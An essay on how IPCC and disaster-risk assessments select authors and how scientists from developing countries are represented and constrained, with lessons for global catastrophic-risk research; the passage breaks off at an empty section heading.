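# Broadening who writes global risk assessments: lessons from the IPCC and disaster-risk bodies for catastrophic-risk research

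## What international scientific assessments are and who takes part in them

An international scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge and summarise existing research for governments. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. It finished its first assessment report (AR1) in 1990 and is now preparing its seventh (AR7). Disaster-risk bodies publish related reports, and governments have recently commissioned two assessments of artificial intelligence.

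Scientists from a fairly small group of rich countries have written much of this work. Research on global catastrophes has the same imbalance. It is a small field based mostly in Britain and the United States, although the dangers it studies threaten everyone. Climate and disaster scientists have spent decades trying to bring in researchers from poorer countries, with uneven results. The practical question is which of their methods catastrophe researchers could borrow.

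Assessment authors review other people's research. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, describes the job as compiling and evaluating published findings, preferably from scientific journals. Evaluating them takes judgement, because authors must decide which studies to include, how to interpret conflicting results, and how much confidence to place in the conclusions. People therefore argue about who sits on the team, even though its members run no experiments. Authors cannot, however, assess research that nobody has done. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, found that the first two rounds of IPCC reports often drew global conclusions from data on a few developed countries. He thought that only a more regional focus and new research in developing countries would fill the gap.

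### From outline to approval

The procedures that the IPCC (2013) amended at a session in Batumi prescribe a common order of steps for its reports. A special report on climate change and cities, part of the AR7 round, is going through them now. When the IPCC agreed the outline in 2024, it set this timetable:

| Step | Planned dates |
|---|---|
| Call for author nominations | 9 August to 20 September 2024 |
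| Selection of authors | 23 September to 19 December 2024 |
| First and second author meetings | 10–15 March and 21–25 July 2025 |
| Expert review of the first draft | 17 October to 12 December 2025 |
| Third author meeting | 12–16 January 2026 |
| Government and expert review of the second draft | 8 May to 3 July 2026 |
| Fourth author meeting | 3–7 August 2026 |
| Final government stage before approval | 11 December 2026 to 5 February 2027 |

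The outline is drafted before any of this happens. The IPCC has three Working Groups, which cover physical climate science (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (Working Group II) and mitigation (Working Group III). A Bureau of elected scientists leads the organisation. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the Bureau selects experts for a scoping meeting from people nominated by governments, observer organisations and Bureau members, and those experts draft the outline. The Panel, which consists of the member governments, then decides whether to go ahead and settles the scope, schedule and budget. Authors have little room to add a subject afterwards, so a government that wants a topic covered does best to raise it during scoping.

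The IPCC sends its call for authors to focal points, the government offices that nominate a country's experts and handle its IPCC correspondence. Observer organisations can also nominate people, and the Bureau can add experts whose publications it knows. A scientist whose focal point never replies can therefore still be nominated or added, but only if somebody in the system already knows their work. For AR6, the IPCC selected 743 people from about 2,827 nominations, roughly one in four, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). For the cities report, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said he hoped for "the most diverse and inclusive group of authors yet" (Bulgarian Ministry of Environment and Water, *IPCC approves outlines of the first two reports*).

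Members of a chapter team have quite different amounts of power over the text. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, passed on to its members a call for nominations that describes their duties. Coordinating lead authors take overall responsibility for a major part of the report, in practice a chapter. Lead authors write designated sections of it. Contributing authors supply text, graphs or data for the lead authors to work into the draft, and do not take part in author meetings. Review editors help to find reviewers and check that the team has dealt with their comments. Lead authors and coordinating lead authors are volunteers, according to another factsheet from the IPCC (2021), so they do the work on their employers' time or their own.

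Outside experts review the first draft, and governments join them for the second. The IPCC invites nominees who were not selected to register as reviewers. This gives them some say, but reviewers can only comment, and the chapter team decides what to change.

Governments' last role is to approve each report's short summary for policymakers, which their delegates do line by line in a plenary session. The long chapters behind the summary do not need line-by-line approval. Delegates can also refuse to approve a report. A chapter in AR2 valued a life at $1.5 million in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and at $150,000 in developing countries. Developing-country governments objected, and in July 1995 the Working Group III report became the first in the IPCC's history to fail to win plenary approval. Agrawala thought that closer supervision of how the authors answered their reviewers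 would have prevented this. The IPCC created the post of review editor a few years later.

### The first report and the committee on developing countries

From the start, the founders of the IPCC cared about who took part, mainly for political reasons. Scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, in 1985 had already agreed that serious warming was likely. Most of them came from developed countries and all of them spoke only for themselves, which Agrawala gives as one reason their conclusions were not enough to support a treaty. An intergovernmental panel would commit governments to the findings. The March 1988 letter inviting countries to join set out two conflicting aims, equitable geographic representation and a panel "small enough so that it can function effectively". The IPCC soon dropped its plan for a small core membership in each working group so that more developing countries could attend.

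The authorship of AR1 was still narrow. Thirty-five authors from 12 countries compiled the Working Group I report, and men from North America and western Europe dominated the author lists as a whole. Early on, Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC, warned a colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had played no part. He asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?"

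He proved partly right. Agrawala reports that the IPCC's limited success in engaging developing countries during AR1 left Brazil and Mexico in particular "very suspicious" of it. They pressed the UN General Assembly to take over preparing a climate treaty, and in 1990 it did. Many African governments, however, supported the IPCC. Apart from this distrust, Brazil and Mexico also argued that climate policy was tied to development and so should not be left to technical experts alone.

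In June 1989 the IPCC set up a Special Committee on the Participation of Developing Countries. France chaired it, and the other members were Algeria, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Norway, the United States and the Soviet Union. The IPCC published the committee's findings as a summary for policymakers (IPCC, 1990). Later writing often dates them to 1992 because the IPCC reprinted them in a volume that year.

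The committee named five obstacles:

- **Information.** Many countries could not work out, for instance, how a given rise in sea level would affect their own coast.
- **Communication.** Only a few countries had designated a focal point, and those offices often did not know where to send a document for review.
- **People.** The few available experts could hardly leave their national duties.
- **Institutions.** It was often unclear which ministry had charge of a climate question.
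- **Money.** Some countries could not have attended a single meeting without help with travel.

Travel was the obstacle the IPCC could address fastest. It had budgeted 222,510 Swiss francs for developing-country travel in 1989 and spent about 384,000, which paid for 85 trips by 80 experts. For 1990 it set aside 794,000 francs, half of its whole budget, and had overspent that before the committee finished writing. The number of developing countries attending rose quickly, from 11 at the first plenary session in November 1988 to 17 at the second and 33 at the third, in February 1990, when they outnumbered the 27 industrialised countries present. The committee noticed that every new participant added to the travel bill.

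The committee wanted wider participation mostly for the sake of fairness and to get a treaty. Industrialised countries produced about 75% of greenhouse gas emissions, while 75% of the world's people lived in developing countries, which might suffer gravely from a problem they had done little to cause. The committee thought that no group of nations could manage the climate alone and that any convention would require full participation. Countries also needed enough expertise of their own to judge the science and their options before they signed anything. The committee hardly argued that a wider set of authors would improve the science in the reports. It came closest when it asked for an end to the unevenness in climate data between the hemispheres.

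The committee focused on countries, and often on their governments. In 1993 the IPCC adopted rules for scientists, requiring every AR2 chapter to have at least one lead author from a developing country and each working group to be co-chaired by one scientist from a developed country and one from a developing country. By then the committee had lapsed. It had asked for a mandate to monitor its own recommendations but did not meet again after AR1.

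### What "from a developing country" can mean

A rule like the one from 1993 requires a definition of who counts as a developing-country scientist. A hydrologist with a Nepali passport and a Dutch doctorate who works at a university in Colorado would count by citizenship, but not by workplace or training. A German economist on the staff of an institute in Nairobi would count only by workplace.

The best test depends on what the count is for. Citizenship may matter most to a government that wants its nationals included. Place of work is a better guide to an author's library access, internet connection and teaching load, and to their everyday knowledge of a region. Training gives some indication of an author's methods and professional networks. An author who is a citizen of an underrepresented country and works there may still have trained in the same few departments as the rest of the team.

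National income varies within all of these groups. "Developing country" covers China and Brazil, which have large research systems, as well as Malawi and Nepal, so a chapter can satisfy the rule without including anyone from the poorest countries. The World Bank's income groups, which sort countries by income per head, show these differences. IPCC statistics often obscure them further by combining developing countries with "economies in transition", chiefly the formerly communist countries of eastern Europe and central Asia. "Global South" has no official membership, and writers define it differently.

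Counts of participating countries depend on how the countries are classified. The special committee counted 11 developing countries at the first IPCC plenary, while Agrawala counted 14 countries outside the OECD. The difference is probably due to the Soviet Union and its allies, which were outside the OECD but not developing countries in the usual sense.

### Access and active participation

Even an accurate count of participants does not show what they do in an assessment. Yamineva (2017), in *Lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on inclusiveness*, bases her study of the IPCC on a distinction between access, which is having a place in the assessment, and active participation, which is having the means and the standing to influence the text.

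The special committee recognized the difference between access and participation in 1990, when it wrote that full participation "implies more than physical presence at meetings". It gave the example of a government that could not afford to send an expert and asked someone from the local embassy to attend. The country then appeared on the attendance list but could barely participate, because its delegate might know little about sea levels or energy costs, and a different embassy would cover the next meeting in another capital.

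The distinction applies to both scientists and governments, and a body can do well with one and badly with the other. Agrawala counted 98 non-OECD countries at the 1995 plenary and called the effort to involve governments an unqualified success. He judged the effort to engage developing-country scientists a "limited success", despite the travel money and the rule on lead authors. *Adverse Climate*, a more recent preprint by participants in AR6, collects authors' own accounts of barriers that limited what authors from the Global South, among others, could contribute after their appointment.

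The two problems call for different remedies, and the IPCC's *Inclusivity in the AR7* (2025) lists some of each. Outreach at UN climate conferences and regional meetings addresses access by telling more people that they can seek nomination. A code of conduct for meetings concerns how colleagues treat authors who have already been selected. Access is far easier to measure, and most of the available data are about it.

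### Disaster risk, global catastrophic risk and existential risk

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) helps governments carry out the Sendai Framework, a 2015 agreement on reducing disaster losses, and regularly publishes a global assessment of disaster risk. Specialists see a disaster as the result of a hazard, such as a flood or an earthquake, affecting people who are exposed and vulnerable to it. Much of the knowledge needed to assess disaster risk is therefore local, such as who lives on the flood plain, what the houses are made of and whether people trust the warnings. UNDRR has drawn on outside scientists through advisory groups, and researchers in Latin America, Africa and Asia have built their own regional networks.

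Global catastrophic risk is the risk of severe harm worldwide. Researchers usually study engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced AI. Local knowledge matters here too, for example about how a region would feed itself if trade stopped. But these events are rare or have never happened, so researchers have to rely on models, analogies and expert judgement. The choice of experts therefore matters more than it would in a field with long records to check their judgements against.

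Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed few people. What counts as humanity's prospects is partly a question of values, and specialists in extinction have no special authority on values. The field also has no equivalent of the IPCC, with focal points and a selection committee whose rules could be amended. Who takes part depends on whom universities and institutes hire and what their funders will pay for.

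## How IPCC authors are chosen and what the geographic counts show

The IPCC's Bureau chooses its authors, mostly from government nominees. In August 2025, the IPCC announced that the Bureau had appointed 664 coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors for AR7 from 3,771 nominees, or 18%, compared with about a quarter for AR6. Many scientists from developing countries are never nominated, and those who are nominated are ranked by publication record, which tends to count against them. The Bureau and its support staff then look for some of the people this process has missed.

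### Getting nominated

A scientist normally applies to take part through the national focal point, often an environment ministry or a weather service, which assesses the applications and forwards some of them. The process varies widely between countries, according to Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors (quoted in Tandon 2023, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*). He says some governments advertise the call widely and pass on the CVs they collect, while others make their own selection first, and in some countries a candidate has to be "friendly" to the government.

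Richer countries assign staff to nominating authors. Many of their focal points have a routine for reaching universities and government agencies, and some hold workshops to explain what authors do or ask a committee of experts to help choose nominees. Many poorer countries have nominated nobody. When the IPCC surveyed its focal points, only about half of those in developing countries and economies in transition had nominated anyone for AR4, compared with more than 90% of those in developed countries. The survey is old, and it may understate the gap because focal points that don't respond to calls for nominations may well not respond to surveys either.

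Governments that do nominate may not choose the right people. Standring and Lidskog (2021), in *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, interviewed authors, co-chairs, support staff and two focal points. One interviewee complained that in some countries an administrator runs a closed process and picks senior men who often know nothing about climate change. Scientists from developing countries had told the InterAcademy Council, a body of science academies that reviewed the IPCC in 2010, that focal points either did not know who the relevant experts were or cared more about politics than qualifications. Neither source shows how common these problems are.

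Some candidates find another route to nomination. An African author of AR6 told Tandon that their focal point never replied, so they applied through an international observer organisation. Yamina Saheb, an energy policy analyst with French and Algerian citizenship who works in Paris, first approached the French focal point. It warned her that competition among French applicants would be extremely tough, and she lacked a long list of journal articles because she did not work at a university. On its advice she arranged for Algeria to nominate her, with French support, and the Bureau selected her. This worked because she had a second citizenship and a helpful official. Scientists with neither can drop out before nomination, and the IPCC's statistics omit them because they start with the nominees.

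### Ranking and filling the gaps

Each working group has a technical support unit, a small staff that serves its co-chairs and sorts the nominations. In AR5 and AR6, all three groups judged nominees partly by how much they had published and how often other researchers cited them. The exact measures varied, but one was the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

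Such measures favour people with research money, time to write and good English. Izidine Pinto, a lead author from Mozambique, told Tandon that African scientists are harder to select because they are less likely to publish in high-quality journals. In a Reuters ranking of the top 1,000 climate scientists, more than three quarters worked in Europe or North America. Five worked in Africa, four of them in South Africa. A Bureau that chose strictly from the top of such a list would select hardly any African authors.

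One person interviewed by Standring and Lidskog said that, in practice, the selectors chose authors in three stages. They began with a vote, which "should pick up the best scientifically qualified people". The technical support unit then proposed others to improve the teams' regional balance and diversity. By that point the teams were perhaps 80% full, and the selectors "just went gap hunting" for missing disciplines to fill the remaining places.

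Geography therefore counted only after the candidates with the strongest reputations had been chosen. The interviewee did not say how many places the vote filled, so it is hard to know how many were left for regional balance. The account is also one person's memory of one selection. Standring calls the whole process a "black box" that differs between countries, working groups and assessment cycles.

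The formal rule on developing countries has changed little since 1993. Each chapter team still needs at least one author from a developing country, and should now normally have two or more. Teams have between 6 and 16 lead authors, so two people would make up between an eighth and a third of a team. The selectors also try to pair a coordinating lead author from a developed country with one from a developing country or an economy in transition. Ko Barrett, an IPCC vice-chair during AR6, told Tandon that there is no quota for nationality, because the Bureau must first make sure it has the expertise to cover the outline. Her statement is broadly fair, since the minimum for each chapter is weak. About half of the AR7 authors come from developing countries or economies in transition, so the rule cannot explain most of the progress. The choices of the Bureau and its staff matter more. People still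 argue about whether firmer minimums would lower quality.

Those choices depend heavily on personal knowledge. Another interviewee described telling African researchers about the chance to become authors, then helping Bureau members notice leading people in the region whose academic scores did not reflect their standing. A co-chair with good contacts in Nairobi or Dakar can help bring in such people, but relying on personal knowledge can also keep selection within a circle of acquaintances. Saheb said that Bureau members had published papers with some of the people they selected.

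The full Bureau reviews the lists at the end and can send them back. For AR5, it asked Working Group I to reconsider the geographical balance of its authors. Some of those who had compiled the lists were exasperated and pointed out that many developing-country focal points had nominated no one. Their objection was reasonable, because the Bureau cannot easily make up for the absence of hundreds of scientists who never heard about the call for nominations.

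### The count from AR1 to AR7

Tandon, a journalist at the climate website Carbon Brief, has compiled the longest series on where IPCC authors work, covering coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors. *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team* (Tandon, 2025) reports that the share working at institutions in the global south rose from 10% in AR1 to 38% in AR6. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) reports a share of 42% for AR7. Both articles define the global south as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Japan, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. In the IPCC's own data, experts from developing countries averaged 28% of authors from AR2 to AR5.

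The early figures are shaky because the IPCC secretariat kept no proper records for the first three reports, but it is still clear enough that authorship has spread to more countries. About 100 people from around 20 countries wrote AR1, while the AR7 authors work in 90 countries.

The latest rise looks smaller in absolute numbers. AR6 had 721 authors by the count the IPCC now uses, slightly fewer than in the factsheet quoted earlier. If 38% of them worked in the global south, that is about 274 people, compared with 280 for AR7. Over the same period, the number working in the global north fell from roughly 447 to 384. The comparison is approximate, because Tandon's AR6 percentage includes synthesis report authors and the AR7 one does not. But the record share seems to come mostly from the drop in northern authors. The IPCC's broader category, which includes economies in transition, grew somewhat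 more, from about 317 people to 341.

The authors also come from relatively few countries. Tandon counts 699 authors from the United States and 337 from Britain between 1990 and 2023. South Africa had the most of any African country, with 60. Nigeria, which has the largest population in Africa, had 15, while New Zealand had 67.

Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011), in *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why*, counted authors by country in the first four IPCC assessment reports and tested statistically which national characteristics were associated with having more of them. The number of authors tended to rise with income per head, population and the level of higher education, and to be higher in English-speaking countries. Australia and New Zealand had about five times the global average number of authors.

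A correlation like this cannot show where in the process countries lose out. A rich country has more scientists with long publication lists and also tends to have a better-staffed focal point, so income could matter through either. The difference is important because a government could set up an active focal point fairly cheaply within a year, whereas building a research system takes decades. Australia has had both, along with frequent seats on the Bureau, so its success does not show which matters more.

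### Counting the AR7 authors

The IPCC announced that 51% of the 664 AR7 authors came from developing countries and economies in transition. Tandon downloaded the same list, which gives each author's citizenship and country of work. She found that half were citizens of global south countries but only 280 (42%) worked in one.

| Who counts | AR6 | AR7 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors from developing countries or economies in transition (IPCC) | 44% | 51% |
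| Citizens of global south countries (Tandon) | no figure | 50% |
| Authors working in global south countries (Tandon) | 38% | 42% |
| Authors from low and lower-middle-income countries (World Bank groups) | 14% | no figure |

The gap between 50% and 42% is about 50 people. At least that many authors are citizens of a global south country but work in the north, because a few northern citizens who work in the south narrow the gap. For example, 59 AR7 authors work in Britain, more than in any other country, but 28 of them are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain.

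The gap between citizenship and workplace is even wider in the special report on cities, where 51 of the 97 authors are citizens of global south countries and 39 work in one. IPCC scientists have told Tandon that people from the global south often find it easier to apply through a northern institution. If so, some of the gap comes from the nomination process and the rest from ordinary academic migration.

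The IPCC's 51% is so close to the citizenship figure that the IPCC probably counts by citizenship too, although its categories differ from Tandon's. A Ukrainian scientist in Kyiv raises the IPCC's percentage because Ukraine is an economy in transition, but Tandon counts all of Europe as global north. The IPCC's regional figures also suggest that it counts by citizenship. *Progress Reports Gender Action Team* (2026) puts Africa at 15.7% of AR7 authors, or about 104 people, but Tandon counted only about 70 who work in Africa. Roughly a third of the authors whom the IPCC lists as African therefore seem to work on another continent. Ten of the 70 or so are at the University of Cape Town.

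Place of work may be a better guide than citizenship to what authors know of a region, but it is also imperfect. Thirteen AR7 authors work at institutions in Saudi Arabia, including one at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and only five of the 13 are Saudi citizens. All 13 count as global south, as does anyone at a well-funded university in Singapore or South Korea. Of the 29 Indian citizens on the list, 9 work abroad, some in Nepal and Malaysia, and such moves within the global south do not change its total.

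Neither measure separates poor countries from middle-income ones. Countries in the World Bank's low and lower-middle-income groups supplied only 14% of authors in the AR6 cycle. Even that figure overstates the poorest countries' share, because the lower-middle group includes India, which has a large research system and has supplied more IPCC authors than France. Most of the growth since 1990 has come from countries richer than these, such as China and Brazil.

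The figures also don't show where authors trained. *Patterns of Authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) traced where the roughly 270 people who wrote the AR5 report on mitigation had studied and worked, and which of them had published together. Most had trained at a set of institutions dominated by American and British ones, and a fairly small group regularly wrote papers together. Many authors from the global south belonged to professional networks centred on the north.

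Two of the Brazilian authors whom Tandon interviewed have careers like this. José Marengo was born in Peru, took his doctorate in the United States and then moved to Brazil, and he has worked on eight IPCC reports. Emilio La Rovere took his doctorate in France and came to climate research through French colleagues. Both count as global south authors by any of these measures. But they have also spent decades working in Brazil and know its energy system and weather as few outsiders do. Corbera and colleagues mapped careers and co-authorship, which are at best indirect evidence of what people think. Still, their findings are a good reason not to assume that authors from more countries will bring a wider range of methods and views.

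All these percentages leave out contributing authors, whom chapter teams invite informally, often from among their own colleagues. Ho-Lem and colleagues found that 90% of contributing authors to the first four reports came from the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the UN climate treaty, which include several economies in transition. The Bureau does not choose contributing authors, so its efforts at balance do not apply to them.

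The IPCC is now considering whether to count authors by citizenship or residence. Draft recommendations from its September 2025 expert meeting on gender, diversity, equity and inclusivity encourage the Bureau to work out which is the better basis for selection. They also suggest that the Bureau could consider minimum numbers for some subregions and groups, and that a task group should look at whether travel funding should depend on citizenship or residence. The participants did not agree on everything, and the recommendations are not binding. If the Bureau selected by residence, it could no longer improve a chapter's balance by appointing a Ghanaian professor in London, and would have to find someone in Accra.

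### The United States withdraws

Almost 30% of AR1 authors came from the United States, but the share fell to about 10% by AR6, mostly because the number of authors from other countries grew. In February 2025, President Trump withdrew the United States from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, and federal scientists received orders to stop their IPCC work. The State Department also cancelled the usual process for nominating American authors while the call for AR7 was open.

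Ten American universities that already had observer status at the IPCC took over the job, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. They joined with the American Geophysical Union, a large scientific society, and set up a web portal for nominations within weeks. They used the same route as the African author whose focal point never replied, but the Americans had wealthy institutions with observer status and a professional society to organise them. Observer organisations can evidently stand in for a government, at least in a country whose scientists are already well organised. The universities have since made the arrangement more permanent through the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, whose member institutions can nominate experts directly, according to its *USAA-IPCC* page.

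Tandon counted 55 AR7 authors working at US institutions, down from 74 in AR6. Inside Climate News, citing IPCC records, reported 46, perhaps because it did not count foreign citizens at American universities. Almost no federal scientists remain. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in AR6 and has one in AR7, who is listed as having retired in April 2025. Five Americans are writing the special report on cities, and philanthropic money has paid for their travel to its meetings.

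This had a small effect on the geographic balance. The United States lost 19 authors between the two reports, less than a third of the overall drop in northern authors. If it had kept all 74 and nothing else had changed, the share of authors working in the global south would have been 41% instead of 42%. Pamela McElwee, a professor at Rutgers University who helped run the nominations, said she was not concerned about the lower number "because it's made space for other folks". She worried more about whether the remaining authors would get support and be free to speak.

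The US government went further in January 2026 by quitting the IPCC, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report from October that describes the United States as the organisation's biggest funder. The report still gives the IPCC 195 member states, the same number as before the withdrawal, so it is unclear what quitting has formally changed. There was no sign of a return by late November. That month, Trump claimed that the IPCC had withdrawn its own climate science, a claim that *Тръмп*, a Bulgarian news report from Dir.bg, described as false.

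The loss of American money may affect the author mix more than the loss of American authors. In October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed to agree on a budget for the rest of the AR7 cycle, which left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis", as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported. A few weeks later, scientists working on the reports warned about the shortage in an open letter (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). The IPCC's trust fund pays for authors from developing countries and economies in transition to attend meetings, while developed countries are expected to pay for their own. If the fund runs short, the authors it supports, whom the Bureau worked hardest to find, could be the first to miss meetings.

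## What limits developing-country scientists once they are on an author team

Scientists from developing countries who join an IPCC chapter team have the same title as the other lead authors but usually have less paid time, less help and access to fewer journals, and they often have to argue in a second language. These disadvantages add up over the years an assessment takes, and the authors with more time and help end up shaping more of the chapter. The IPCC has paid for travel since its first report. Its later remedies have had mixed results or are too new to judge.

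Most of the evidence is people's accounts of their own experience. The InterAcademy Council collected written comments through a questionnaire for its 2010 review of the IPCC. Gay-Antaki and Liverman (*Climate for women in climate science*, 2018) surveyed women who had written for the IPCC and got more than 100 replies, many of them positive. Neither used a random sample, so the answers show what problems authors have met but not how common they are. Hannah Hughes's *The Order of Scientific Assessment* relies heavily on interviews with authors and Bureau members, most of them from 2010 and 2011. Yamineva studied how developing countries and non-governmental organisations take part in the IPCC's work.

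The rest is testimony from people who worked on AR6. *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion* (Caretta and Maharaj, 2024) is a two-page comment reflecting on the pair's own time as authors. Shobha Maharaj then led *Adverse Climate* (2025), an essay by 21 current and former IPCC authors from about 20 countries, so the two pieces are not independent. The essay consists of personal stories, mainly from Working Group II, and there is no way to tell how many of that group's other authors had similar experiences. *Back to basics for the IPCC* (Slade, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) is by former members of the technical support units, who dealt with many chapter teams. They helped to run some of the arrangements they criticise, which makes their criticism more believable.

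### The first meeting

Chapter teams first meet at a five-day conference, where each team settles a detailed outline, divides up the sections and sets its deadlines. In AR6, according to Hughes, newcomers made up 61% of authors in Working Group I, 53% in Working Group II and 45% in Working Group III. Slade and colleagues say newcomers get no formal induction beyond the written procedures and some guidance on technical matters such as expressing uncertainty. They therefore learn how the IPCC works at the same meeting that decides who writes what. A newcomer at a large European institute can probably ask a colleague for help, but someone who is the only IPCC author in their country has no such colleague.

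The teams work in English, often quickly. Hughes's interviewees and some of the women in Gay-Antaki and Liverman's survey reported that less fluent speakers have trouble following heated arguments and are unlikely to interrupt. The team may have moved on before these speakers can phrase an objection.

Even scientists who speak good English may not be listened to. One African woman told Gay-Antaki and Liverman that she spoke very good English, was as qualified as the others and was confident, "but I was never listened to". The only reason she could think of was that she was an African woman. In the IPCC's own survey of participants, the gaps between men's and women's answers were widest in Latin America and the Caribbean, where women were three to more than eight times as likely as men to answer negatively about gender balance and bias. This difference is lost when developing-country authors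 are counted without separating men from women.

When coordinating lead authors from a developed and a developing country shared a chapter, the developed-country author really led, according to all of Hughes's interview evidence. This matters because the leaders edit everyone's sections into a single chapter and get the text back after each review. They usually also help draft the summary for policymakers. Hughes thinks their control over the content grows with the time and institutional support they have. If so, a co-leader with an assistant and a light teaching load will tend to take over from one who has neither, even when both want to share the work.

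The interviews are old, and the leaders within each pair may have become more equal since. But Maharaj and her co-authors describe colleagues in AR6 who marginalised contributions from the global south even in discussions of supposedly objective science. They blame the "meritocracy myth", in which privileged scientists take credit for their success and overlook the advantages behind it.

### Unpaid months

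Authors return home after the first meeting to write. The IPCC tells candidates to expect several months of work over the cycle, with the heaviest periods towards the end, and does not pay them. AR6 took much more time than its authors had expected. Slade and colleagues say this affected women, parents of young children, early-career researchers and authors from the global south differently from other authors. At the end of the cycle, the working group co-chairs warned that a significant number of authors would not take part again or would not recommend it to others.

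How much time authors can give to an assessment depends heavily on their employers. Some institutions release their scientists from other duties, but Slade and colleagues found that authors from the global south had particular trouble getting released. Low pay also pushes some academics into consultancy. In countries with few climate specialists, the same people may also be working on national and regional assessments. Hughes, citing Yamineva's earlier research, reports that some developing-country authors joined at the start but dropped out as the work grew.

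Many coordinating lead authors in developed countries also have a research assistant, paid for by their government or institute, who compiles lists of papers and builds the reference database. Before AR7, developing-country authors had no comparable funding. Authors without an assistant have to do this work themselves, which leaves them less time to think about the chapter's argument.

India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China have asked for more time for AR7, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*. They argue partly that a slower timetable would be more inclusive, because scientists in poorer countries struggle to take leave for unpaid work. An IPCC author from the global south disagreed in an opinion article for Climate Home News, writing that in their experience inclusion comes from active support, not longer timelines. The AR6 experience supports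 this view, since active participation fell when the pandemic and a late synthesis report prolonged the cycle.

Some deadlines leave authors too little time to draft, but publishing later also prolongs their unpaid work. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Zambia's government has proposed keeping to an earlier date, preventing reviews of different reports from overlapping, and giving participants more support. This seems better than a delay because it would reduce the workload when it is heaviest.

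### Getting hold of the literature

An assessment author's main job is to read research, and many developing-country authors cannot get the papers they need. Their universities subscribe to few international journals, and slow or expensive internet makes even free articles harder to find and download.

Finding papers is expensive too. Researchers commonly search the literature with two commercial databases, Scopus and Web of Science. A Texas A&M University Libraries report put the yearly cost at about $140,000 for Scopus and more than $212,000 for Web of Science, according to The Intercept's *How Scientists From the “Global South” Are Sidelined at the IPCC* (2022). Saheb, the French-Algerian energy analyst whom Algeria nominated, told The Intercept that anyone without access to these databases was "out".

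The IPCC has long known that some authors lack access to journals, and it has tried to fix this in each recent cycle. For AR4, the support unit of Working Group I persuaded several publishers to give its authors free access to their journals. The plan was to extend this to all three groups for AR5. But Working Group III could only offer a database and encourage its authors to share papers, so some of them again depended on teammates.

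For AR6, authors from the global south could use the UN Environment Programme's library, but Slade and colleagues call this provision ineffective. Authors could not run their own searches and had to send requests to a librarian and wait. The library also lacked many of the papers, so they ended up asking northern co-authors for copies. Authors in that position can read the studies their colleagues already know about but have little chance of discovering ones their colleagues have missed. Finding those missed studies is one of the main reasons for having authors from more places.

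Maharaj's *FAQs*, which accompany *Adverse Climate*, mention expanded journal access for AR7 as progress. A fair way to judge the new arrangement is Slade and colleagues' test of whether authors can search the whole literature themselves and open what they find. Nobody has yet reported whether it passes.

### Travel, visas and online meetings

The oldest remedy is travel money, which now comes from the IPCC Trust Fund. The fund depends on voluntary contributions from member countries and money from UN bodies, and it also pays for publishing and translating reports.

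The fund gets people to meetings, and the growth in authors from poorer countries would have been hard to manage without it. But Slade and colleagues describe "painfully long and arduous" itineraries that in some cases made it impossible for the traveller to take part. IIED (2026), a briefing from the International Institute for Environment and Development, lists visa and travel restrictions among the barriers. The briefing is based on interviews with nine authors of IPCC and biodiversity assessments, all with experience of Indigenous knowledge, so it can't be used to estimate how often visa problems keep authors at home.

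The budget deadlock also means the fund could run out by 2028, according to bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an essay by a former IPCC author. Delegates are due to meet online from 1 to 3 December 2026 to try again to break the deadlock.

During the pandemic, the AR6 author meetings moved online, which avoided visas and travel costs but was worse for some authors. Julia Steinberger, a professor at Lausanne and an AR6 author, told The Intercept that researchers broke lockdown rules to reach their offices because their home connections could not handle Zoom. The office connections often failed as well. She said many "were cut off from the process altogether". Saheb described a colleague in Dar es Salaam who fell behind the rest of the team simply because of computer problems.

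Steinberger complained that the IPCC and research institutions had saved a lot of money on flights and hotels and spent little or none of it on equipment for these authors. The IPCC's press office did not respond to the magazine's questions. Debra Roberts, a co-chair of Working Group II, also mentioned patchy internet and language as problems in online meetings, according to PreventionWeb's *Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations*. Slade and colleagues add unreliable electricity, awkward time zones and a lack of access to Google Docs in some countries. None of these accounts includes a count of authors who dropped out of the discussions.

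After a week of sharing the same internet connection at a meeting, authors go home to very different ones. Slade and colleagues propose using the Trust Fund to pay for computers, software and internet subscriptions, and point out that a year of broadband could often cost less than one flight. This would help with drafting as well as meetings, and is probably the cheapest useful change the IPCC could make.

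The draft recommendations from the IPCC's September 2025 expert meeting go further and suggest making hybrid meetings, with some people in the room and others online, the default. That would help an author who is refused a visa or cannot leave a sick child. But it would be a mistake to use hybrid meetings as a reason to fly in fewer authors from poor countries, because the informal conversations that settle much of a chapter would then happen mostly among authors from rich countries.

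### Were the wrong people appointed?

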